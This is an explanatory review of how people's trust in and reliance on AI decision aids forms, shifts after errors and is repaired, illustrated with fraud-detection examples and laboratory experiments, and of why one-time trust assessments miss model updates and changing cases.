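# Modelling trust and explainability as they change in human-AI work

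## What do trust, reliance and explanation mean when people work with AI?

Many people now make decisions at work with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Radiologists read scans alongside software that marks suspicious areas, and bank analysts review payments that a model has flagged as possible fraud. The person makes the final decision, so the result depends both on how good the system is and on whether the person accepts its output at the right times. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, examined this problem in autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers long before modern AI, and trust is one of their central concepts.

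Trust changes as people use a system. Good or bad advice can shift it, and so can a heavier workload or a new version of the system. Modelling these changes requires separate terms for what a person thinks of a system, what the person does with it, and how good the system is, because people use "trust" loosely for all three in everyday speech.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an action

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Much later work adopts this definition. A bank analyst who could verify every fraud warning instantly and for free would have little need to trust the model.

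Reliance is what the person does with the output, whether accepting, checking or rejecting it. Lee and See separated trust from reliance using a chain borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The analyst believes that the model catches most stolen cards, feels able to depend on it, means to act on its warnings, and then acts on one. Operators may trust a system and still leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) noted in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system that they do not much trust. Some researchers define trust further along the chain, as a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See objected that this definition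 makes it easy to mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for the effects of trust.

Skitka's *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students ran a simplified flight simulation, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid's recommendations were right 94% of the time, but the students estimated about 82%. They also knew that their gauges were always accurate. Yet when the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendations, which happened six times, the students followed the aid 3.92 times on average. An estimate of accuracy is a belief that precedes trust, not trust itself, and the participants were students rather than pilots. Even so, their low opinion of the aid would suggest far more checking than this.

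### When reliance goes wrong

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard terms for failures in the use of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor poorly or make bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. Abuse is automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and designers and managers who do this push people towards misuse or disuse.

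Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. Its crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who ignore how rare the target is. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches nearly all fraud but also flags 1% of honest payments. About ten of every eleven warnings will be false. An analyst who starts to ignore the warnings is right that most are false, but will also miss the fraud that the detector catches.

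Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated aid's output over other available information. Skitka divided the resulting errors into commission errors, where people follow a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. In her experiment, the aid failed to flag six events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. But students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7.

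A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats automation bias and complacency (poor monitoring of a system that seems dependable) as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central role. Automation bias also occurs with AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

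### Matching trust to the system

Trust in a system is too high when it exceeds the system's trustworthiness, meaning how well the system deserves trust on the task at hand. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system trustworthy in a scenario when it meets the user's requirements there. A fraud model may therefore deserve trust on card payments but not on company invoices. A system's trustworthiness also changes over time, as developers modify it or as sensors and hardware age.

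Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness, or the process of bringing the two together. Lee and See use the term for the level of trust, calling trust above the system's capability overtrust and trust below it distrust. They also describe two properties that can be poor even when trust matches capability on average. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the fraud model is right 95% of the time on cards and 60% on invoices, but the analyst trusts it almost equally on both, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of the system or moments in time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts particular functions or modes to different degrees instead of holding one opinion of the whole system. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment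 changes in capability as well as the long-run trend.

People form trust from different kinds of information, which Lee and See grouped under performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, now and in the past, such as how much fraud the model has caught. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. An analyst who learns that the model was designed to detect card fraud has a reason to doubt it on invoices even before it makes a mistake there. Trust that rests on several of these kinds of information can be quite stable, and is less fragile than trust that rests on only one.

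### Thirty disagreements

The amount of trust a person has in an AI is different from the ability to use that trust well, as an example shows. An analyst and an AI each judge payments as honest or fraudulent, and they disagree on 30. The AI is right in 20 of these cases and the analyst in the other 10, because with only two possible answers, exactly one of them must be right. The analyst then sees the AI's answer and may switch to it.

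The example leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from them. For cases where they disagreed, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines three quantities. The switch rate is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person does not switch to.

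| | Cautious analyst | Trusting analyst | Always switches | Perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Switch rate | 16/30 | 26/30 | 30/30 | 20/30 |
| Under-reliance | 8/20 | 2/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Over-reliance | 4/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 |
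| Correct at the end | 18 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The trusting analyst gets two more cases right than the cautious one, although over-reliance has doubled. When the AI and the analyst disagree, the AI is right more often, so almost any extra switching to its answer increases the number of correct cases. The trusting analyst is worse at discrimination, the ability to tell the cases where the system is right from those where it is wrong. The cautious analyst switches in 60% of the cases where the AI is right and 40% of those where it is wrong, a gap of 20 percentage points. The trusting analyst's gap is only 10 points, and they do no better overall than someone who always switches.

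The right switch rate would not guarantee a good result either. An analyst who switched in 20 cases, the same number the AI gets right, could finish with anywhere from 10 to all 30 correct, depending on which 20 they were. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the same calculation in percentages. If an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, joint accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

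*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to measure this distinction. It compares the real person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often. If this decision-maker could always tell when the AI was right, they would use the cautious analyst's 16 switches only on those cases and get 26 correct. The cautious analyst's 12 errors then divide into 4 from switching too seldom and 8 from switching in the wrong cases. The trusting analyst's 10 errors divide into 6 from switching too often and 4 from switching in the wrong cases. Having 4 such errors rather than 8 doesn't necessarily mean the trusting analyst chose better, since someone who switches nearly every time has few choices left to get wrong. Guo and colleagues use a more forgiving ideal, a person who makes the best use of the available information, because that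 information may not be enough to tell in every case whether the AI is right.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues against judging reliance by how each case turned out, and proposes asking whether the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly in deferring to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case where it fails. By that standard, an analyst who cannot tell the 30 cases apart should switch to the AI's answer in all of them and accept ten errors. Most experiments still judge reliance by outcome, which shows where the errors fall, but a high over-reliance rate does not prove that anyone behaved unreasonably.

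Real people show much the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical data, with a written explanation for each. People with the fullest display followed right advice more often than those with the barest (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). They made more correct decisions (66.9% against 61.8%), though still fewer than the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI. Across the four displays, the differences in following right advice were statistically clear, while the differences in overriding wrong advice were not. The fuller display increased agreement with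 the AI, but nothing in the data suggests that it helped people spot errors.

### Explanations, scores and track records

In loose usage, "explanation" covers several kinds of information that a system shows its user. Strictly, an explanation is information about why the system gave an output, for example that a payment looks fraudulent because it goes to an account opened yesterday and is ten times the customer's usual amount. A confidence score, such as an 82% chance of fraud, is also about a single case but gives no reasons. A track record, such as 91 correct warnings out of the last 100, describes the system's performance across many cases. Transparency is a wider term for the amount and kind of information a system shows about its reasoning, performance and limits. As Liebherr and colleagues summarise them, the European Union's 2019 principles for trustworthy AI treat documentation and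 telling users what a system can and cannot do as parts of transparency.

These could help with different parts of the 30-case problem. A track record can correct the overall level of trust, and Guo and colleagues suggest it as the remedy for people who misjudge how often the AI is right. It cannot separate one case from the next, because it is the same for all of them. A confidence score varies from case to case, so it can support discrimination if high scores go with right answers. An explanation can also support discrimination if the person can check the reasons and notice a bad one.

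Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation derived from the case and the AI's output contains nothing new for a perfectly rational person who already has both. Such an explanation is therefore useful only if it helps real people, who have limited time and attention, see what they would otherwise miss. Whether it does has to be tested, and one experiment gives reason for caution. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions alongside AI, and the features of explanations that won people's trust differed from those that predicted a correct answer. Experiments also have to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of seeing the AI's prediction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did this by revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages.

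### The operational workflow

Most of these definitions describe one person using one system to make one decision. In an operational workflow, the whole sequence of human and AI steps through which an organisation does its work, the same people handle similar cases repeatedly, usually under time pressure. They hand cases to colleagues, and their decisions have consequences beyond the workflow. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) therefore treats trust as a process that develops over many interactions and is also affected by other users, reputation and conflicting goals within the organisation.

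Time pressure changes what counts as sensible reliance. The National Academies point out that it may be right to rely on an AI that performs a task worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important. Handovers also matter, because the next person may see a verdict without knowing whether anyone checked it. For example, an investigator who receives a payment marked as fraud could assume that a colleague had assessed it, when the colleague had only clicked to accept the AI's verdict.

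The ranking of the two analysts can reverse if one kind of error does more harm than the other. The count of 18 against 20 treats all errors alike. The cautious analyst wrongly rejects the AI's answer 8 times and wrongly accepts it 4 times, while the trusting analyst wrongly rejects it twice and wrongly accepts it 8 times. If a wrong acceptance does more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the cautious analyst does the organisation less harm overall.

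Repetition matters most when conditions change. Suppose criminals adopt a method that is new to the model, and the model is now right in only 10 of 30 disagreements. If both analysts keep switching at their old rates, the cautious analyst still gets 18 right, but the trusting analyst, who previously did better, drops from 20 to 13.

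## How does trust change as people use a system?

The two analysts kept switching at their old rates after the fraud model got worse. Real people notice at least some failures and adjust, though often too late or by the wrong amount. Researchers have studied these adjustments mainly by having people use an imperfect system many times and rate their trust after each use.

### The simulated plant

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated pasteurisation plant. The volunteers could put each of the plant's two pumps and its heater under automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately.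 Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in others that worked independently of it.

Whether operators took over by hand depended on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the automation. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the plant, some of which also measured operators' confidence in their own manual control. Trust and self-confidence, combined with each operator's standing bias for or against automatic control, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three controllers. The biases explained part of that variation, and they matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. Lee and Moray (1994) summarise the central finding as people using the automation when their trust in it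 exceeds their self-confidence, and taking over when their self-confidence is higher. An operator who has lost some trust may therefore leave a pump on automatic because they doubt that they could run it better.

Operators also checked controllers more often when they distrusted them. But once they had switched a pump to manual, they could no longer see whether its automatic controller had recovered, so they got no evidence that might restore their trust. An AI that only gives advice is easier to monitor, because its answer appears whether or not the person follows it. Even so, an analyst who dismisses a fraud warning learns whether it was right only if someone later investigates the payment.

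### Failures weigh more than successes

Two faults in 50 trials are rare, and people might react strongly to any rare event. Yang and colleagues therefore tested an aid that failed often. Seventy-five people studied a series of pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, said which of two pictures they had seen. They made a first choice, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

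| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person's own choices were the same, wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. If that ratio held at every level of trust, an aid would have to be right about three times in four to keep trust steady. After the last trial, average trust was 56.6 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 for the 80% aid and 81.6 for the 90% aid. People lost more trust in the less reliable aids because those aids failed more often, and Yang and colleagues found no sign that they also reacted more strongly to each failure.

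A simple running average would produce an asymmetry similar to this one, which people often call a negativity bias. If someone has seen 15 right answers out of 20, the average is 75%. One more right answer raises it by 1.2 percentage points, while one more wrong answer lowers it by 3.6. When an aid is usually right, a failure is more surprising and more informative than a success. But a running average would also make the asymmetry much larger for the 90% aid than for the 70% aid, and the experiment did not detect such a difference.

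Identical advice affected trust differently depending on how the person did, which is the clearer evidence of bias. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when someone gave up a right answer because of it, but by 3.7 when they kept their answer, so people partly forgave errors that did no harm. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's first choice had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right. An aid that mostly agrees with a skilled user will therefore build trust slowly, even if it is excellent.

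### Errors made with confidence

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, so users also have to learn how far to trust the scores. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when the scores mislead. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the outcome. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with confidence of 45–85% when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. For one group, the AI got questions 11 to 15 all wrong, with confidence of 70–100%, then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions.

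The group that saw confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal questions. They also judged fewer answers correctly, 78% against 89%. A third group saw five right answers with misleadingly low confidence. Their bets were much less affected, but they earned almost as little. After the odd answers they gained 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the group that saw confident errors and 5.2 for the group that saw neither. People seem to resent underconfidence less than overconfidence, although both make confidence scores harder to use.

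In a further experiment, people who had seen five confident errors relearned how to tell right answers from wrong ones but bet less on their judgement. After question 40, they judged 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% for people who had seen none, yet they were still betting 5.3 cents rather than 6.8. The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI. Participants were betting on their own judgement, including when they judged the AI wrong, so a lower bet could reflect self-doubt as well as distrust.

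### Recent events weigh more than old ones

A fault usually damages trust most immediately afterwards, and then its effect fades. In Lee's first experiment, the effects of faults were spread over several trials. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) reports a similar pattern in an experiment that measured drivers' trust in an automated car intersection by intersection. Trust dropped drastically once the drivers saw that the automation was imperfect, then rose again gradually over the last few intersections if nothing else went wrong.

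Giving recent events more weight helps people notice change. Suppose the fraud model is right in 90 of an analyst's first 100 cases, and then, after criminals change their methods, in only 12 of the next 20. Its accuracy over all 120 cases is still 85%, but over the last 20 it is 60%. An analyst who attends mainly to recent cases will see the problem much sooner, but will sometimes react to bad luck, because a model that is consistently right 90% of the time will still make four or more errors in about 13% of runs of 20 cases.

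The effects of old events do not always fade, though. In the betting game, five confident errors still affected people's bets more than 25 normal questions later. A person may recover quickly from an ordinary mistake but remember for much longer that the confidence score once misled them.

### Trust settles with experience

The average person's trust in a system changes less and less as they use it. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) treats this as one of the basic properties of trust, alongside its dependence on the system's performance. The running average again suggests why. A wrong answer lowers a record of 15 right out of 20 by 3.6 percentage points, but lowers a record of 75 out of 100 by only 0.7, because each new case is a smaller part of what the person has seen.

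Settled trust is useful while the system stays the same, since one unlucky case should not change an experienced user's mind. It becomes a problem when the developers release a new version or the cases change. An experienced user may then need many more cases than a newcomer to notice that the system has become worse, or better. Equations that predict trust therefore have to balance settling, which makes trust respond less to new cases, with recency, which gives the latest cases more weight.

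Trust can also settle at the wrong level. The final ratings in Yang and colleagues' experiment ranked the three aids correctly, but these alone cannot show whether people trusted the aids too much or too little, because the ratings are not estimates of accuracy.

### People follow different courses

The average curve hides large differences between people. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* sorts participants into three types. The trust of Bayesian decision makers, named after Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, rises and falls with the system's performance and then settles. Oscillators' trust swings widely, and disbelievers' trust stays very low.

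The sorting was based on how far a person's ratings departed from the model's predictions and how low their trust was on average. "Bayesian" therefore mostly means that the model predicts the person well. The method, k-means clustering, divides people into however many groups the researcher asks for, so finding three groups in one experiment proves little. Finding the same three in other tasks is better evidence. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found them when people made a series of linked decisions with advice from a robot. Disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others and expected less of the robot, while oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers.

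Those experiments used fairly reliable systems. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) looked for the three types with a less reliable one. Their 130 participants kept a drifting circle centred on one screen while checking drone photographs for threats on another, and could see only one screen at a time. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" for each of 100 sites and was right 62% to 70% of the time, depending on the group. The same three types appeared, and disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking the photographs.

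People with very low trust in the detector may have understood how unreliable its alarms were. In the 62% group, it raised 44 alarms, of which 36 were false, and missed two of the ten real threats. A participant who assumed that every site was clear would have been right 90 times out of 100, although they would have missed every threat.

Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's type from seven characteristics, including neuroticism, extraversion and expectations of the technology. Their decision tree was right for 70% of people. The three groups had 91, 25 and 14 members, so placing everyone in the largest group would also have been right 70% of the time. Personality differed between the types on average, but a questionnaire is a weak basis for treating an individual user differently from the start.

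The National Academies also report that after highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to form two clusters, so average trust may not represent anyone. People's general predisposition to trust does not explain well which cluster they end up in. Feedback may contribute, because two operators with almost the same trust can make different decisions about taking manual control. The one who leaves the automation on keeps seeing it work and trusts it more, while the one who takes over sees nothing to change their mind.

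Most of the evidence for these patterns comes from short laboratory tasks. Yang and colleagues' 40 trials took about nine minutes in person, the betting game took under seven, and Chung and Yang's 100 trials lasted ten seconds each. Lee and Moray's study was longer, at three days. In the picture, betting and drone tasks, participants also learned the truth after every trial. At work, people often learn it weeks later or never, which should slow every kind of adjustment in trust. The finding that failures affect trust more than successes do is the best supported, because it appears in both the plant task and the picture task. We can infer little about trust after a year from evidence that it settles within 40 or 100 trials. It is also not yet known whether the three types are stable traits or reactions to a single session's task.

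### Trust can fall while reliance continues

Someone may trust a system less after an error and still follow its advice. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six empirical studies and concluded that drops in reported trust do not consistently bring matching drops in reliance. This conclusion rests on little evidence, because only one of the six studies, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. In that study, trust fell modestly and reliance fell less. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024), higher risk changed people's reported trust more than their reliance.

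Lee and Moray's comparison offers a plausible reason. A person whose trust in the AI drops from 80 to 65 has no reason to stop relying on it if their confidence in their own answer is 50. Their behaviour changes only when their trust falls below 50, so a system that monitored reliance alone would not detect the decline until then.

People also cannot adjust their trust in response to failures they do not recognise. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without AI,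 and 6% and 3% when they could ask it.

Participants with AI gave more answers but fewer right ones. When no money was at stake, participants with AI were right 9.2% of the time across the three experiments that scored accuracy, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without in the one experiment that measured it. Some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

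Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they asked the AI for advice less often (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44) and were right more often, but they still rarely answered "I don't know". In the final experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and participants with money at stake declined to answer only 7% of questions, compared with 39% without AI.

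These experiments did not measure trust or how it changed from question to question. The effect could come from trust in the AI, but Marcoccia and colleagues point out that seeing an answer on the screen may also make it feel easier to commit to one, or that fluent wording may stop people from pausing to think. They also leave open whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right. Even so, the experiments show that the usual way of counting over-reliance is incomplete. In all 30 disagreements, the analysts had first given an answer of their own. A person who would have said "I don't know" has no answer for the AI to overturn, so a count of disagreements would miss the harm.

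### Repairing trust after a failure

Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after a failure. Chung and Yang list apologies, expressions of regret, denials, explanations and promises among the methods that researchers have tried. A system or its operators can also correct the error, or perform well until trust returns. An apology acknowledges the failure but gives the user no evidence about whether it will happen again, whereas an explanation can give some if it identifies the cause.

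The plant experiments suggest that an explanation can help even when nobody has fixed the system. Operators' trust fell after a brief fault and then recovered, but during a lasting fault it kept falling until they understood the problem and learned to work around it. A small fault with unpredictable effects could also reduce trust more than a large but constant one. Similarly, if an analyst learns that the fraud model fails on new suppliers because they have no payment history, the analyst can check those suppliers' payments and keep relying on the model for the rest.

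An explanation can also restore trust that the system does not deserve. Fike and colleagues draw on work by de Visser, Pak and Shaw, who argue that rebuilding trust may take different information than building it did. Users who blame a failure on a temporary outside cause may be slow to stop relying on an unreliable system. For example, telling an analyst that a network fault caused last week's missed fraud would reassure them, but this would be harmful if the real cause were still there.

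Correcting an error fixes the result more easily than it restores trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their university courses in a simulated session with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course. Either the adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, or an AI caught it. The AI either checked at the adviser's request or monitored the session automatically. Every participant ended with a valid schedule.

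People who saw the adviser make a mistake trusted the adviser less, even when an AI caught it. Without AI, the adviser's average trust rating out of 100 was 63.9 with a mistake and 84.6 without one. When the adviser asked the AI to check, the ratings were 67.3 and 83.3. The drop in trust tended to be smallest when the AI monitored automatically, but the differences between the three arrangements could be due to chance. People who saw the AI catch a mistake did not trust the AI significantly more than people who saw no mistake.

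The AI in this experiment was always right, and participants each rated it after a single session of about 17 minutes, so they had little evidence about how good it was. The experiment also compared different people, so it did not record anyone's trust falling and recovering. But it suggests that when organisations use AI to check experts' work, each visible correction may reduce the client's trust in the expert without increasing trust in the AI. Kim and colleagues cite research by Han and Ko (2025) in which later corrections partly repaired trust after a conspicuous error, so trust might recover over a longer relationship.

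Repeated failures should make trust harder to repair, because an apology or a promise implies that the failure was an exception, and another failure of the same kind contradicts that. The betting game tested the simplest form of repair, a return to normal performance without apology or explanation. Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors and found that one error had no statistically clear effect on bets. Three errors lowered bets by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, but seven and nine errors lowered them no further.

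Earnings continued to fall as the number of confident errors rose. People who had seen none later gained 5.3 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents after five errors and 2.9 cents after nine. Up to question 40, the group with nine errors judged 72% of answers correctly, against 92% for the group with none. The nine-error group improved to 84% on the last 20 questions, while the other group stayed at 92%. A few failures made people cautious, and further failures mainly made them worse at telling when the AI was right.

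## Why do fixed trust frameworks fall short in live use?

The people in these experiments revised their trust from one trial to the next. Organisations usually assess how far to trust an AI system once, then rely on the result until somebody repeats the assessment. The assessment may involve checking the system against a list of principles, issuing a certificate, reporting a benchmark score (its result on a standard set of test questions) or surveying the users. A scheme that sets or assesses trust once is a static trust framework.

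### What fixed frameworks contain

The best-known lists name the properties that a trustworthy system should have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed seven in its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. The European Union's expert group had published a similar list in 2019, which Liebherr and colleagues summarise as seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental sustainability, and accountability.

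Applying lists like these to a particular system takes a further step. The European group's method is an online questionnaire that plots the answers on a spider diagram, with one arm for each requirement. Certification goes further, because an independent body inspects the system. For safety-critical uses, Liebherr and colleagues expect developers to give that body a technical description, the source code and an account of the training data.

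Surveys measure the users rather than the system, and their timing can determine the result. Researchers mostly survey people before or after they use a system, because questions in the middle of a task are disruptive. In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, surveys taken just before and just after the first pump fault would have produced very different results for the same operators.

In *On the Establishment of Trust*, Lipps and Sinthungu argue that one-time certification is inadequate because developers retrain systems, organisations move them to new settings, and working practices change. Their argument is conceptual and concerns critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, where one failure can spread to other services. How reliable a fixed assessment remains depends on what has changed since it was made.

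### The model is updated

An update that makes a model more accurate can make its users less accurate. Suppose the fraud model is right on 90 of every 100 payments, and its ten errors all involve new suppliers. An analyst who has learned this checks every new supplier by hand, accepts the model's answer on everything else, and gets all 100 right. The developers then release a version that is right on 93. It fixes nine of the ten old errors but makes six new ones, all on long-standing customers. The analyst still checks only new suppliers, so misses the six new errors and gets 94 right.

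In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) measured the compatibility of an update as the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, that is 84 out of 90, or 93%. Their experiments with people showed that an update that improves the AI's accuracy can make the person and the AI perform worse together. They also retrained models on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, and found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates.

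Their remedy was to penalise new errors more heavily during training, so that the new version keeps more of the old one's successes. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and developers have to choose how much to give up. If developers know where the errors have moved, they could also tell users.

Repeating the assessment after each update would not catch the problem. A second benchmark test would correctly show a rise from 90% to 93%, but the analyst needs to know which payments the model now gets wrong, and the two overall scores do not show that.

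### The cases change

A system can also become less dependable for its users without being changed. For example, a bank might use a fraud alarm with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of fraudulent payments) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of legitimate ones). The bank first uses it on a risky type of overseas transfer, where 20% of payments are fraudulent. The alarm works well, so the bank extends it to a much larger group of payments, of which only 2% are fraudulent.

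| Out of 1,000 payments | 20% are fraudulent | 2% are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 200 | 20 |
| Fraud that the alarm flags | 180 | 18 |
| Fraud that it misses | 20 | 2 |
| Honest payments that it flags | 80 | 98 |
| All alerts | 260 | 116 |
| Alerts that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Cleared payments that are honest | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of cases that are real, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then the share of alerts that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). As *p* falls, there are fewer real cases to detect and more legitimate payments to flag by mistake.

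A certificate or benchmark would normally report sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy, and all three are the same in both columns. An analyst who learned on overseas transfers that about two alerts in three are right will trust the alerts far too much on the new payments. Alerts are less dependable there, but the payments the alarm clears are even more likely to be legitimate than before, so the analyst should not simply trust the alarm less overall. Ignoring the alerts would also be a mistake, because a flagged payment is still almost eight times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one.

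The bank could notice this change before it learns which payments were fraudulent, because the share of payments that the alarm flags falls from 26% to just under 12%. A static framework makes no use of this signal, since nobody monitors the system after the assessment.

The example optimistically holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. When criminals invent a new method, the alarm will probably also catch a smaller share of the fraud. Lipps and Sinthungu cite research showing that models often behave unpredictably in conditions that differ from their training data, and neither column of the table reflects this.

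### The user changes

A survey measures people's trust on the day they answer. An earlier model by Hoff and Bashir, described in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024), helps to show which parts of that trust will last. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, and it is fairly stable. Situational trust depends on the moment, including workload, risk, mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from experience of how the system performs. A single survey mixes all three, so a low rating could come from a sceptical person, a bad week or a system that performs badly.

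The mix of influences on trust also changes with experience. McGrath and colleagues cite evidence that differences between people affect trust most early on, when users know little about the system. Another study they cite found that trust in intelligent robots tends to start low and rise, while trust in AI with no physical body tends to start high and fall. A survey in the first week could therefore overstate how much office workers will trust an AI model a few months later.

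Reliance can change even when trust does not, because reliance also depends on self-confidence. A new analyst who rates their own judgement at 40 out of 100 and their trust in the fraud model at 60 will follow the model. After a year of training, the same analyst may rate their own judgement at 75 and often overrule the model, although a second survey would still show trust at 60. Staff turnover also makes a department's survey out of date, because a survey of last year's analysts does not describe their replacements.

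### An average hides where the system fails

Even a recent score on the right version of a model can mislead, because it combines cases that users need to keep apart. Suppose again that the fraud model is right on 95% of card payments and 60% of invoices. If nine payments in ten are by card, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. That is close to the accuracy the card team sees, but far too high for a clerk who handles only invoices.

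An average also doesn't show whether the system will give the same answer twice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, to test whether a model that solves one also solves the others.

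The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related questions. All five had solved every family of questions at least once, so they were able to do the tasks, but not every time. Weaker models varied much more. One solved nearly every family at least once but succeeded consistently on only 18.6% of them.

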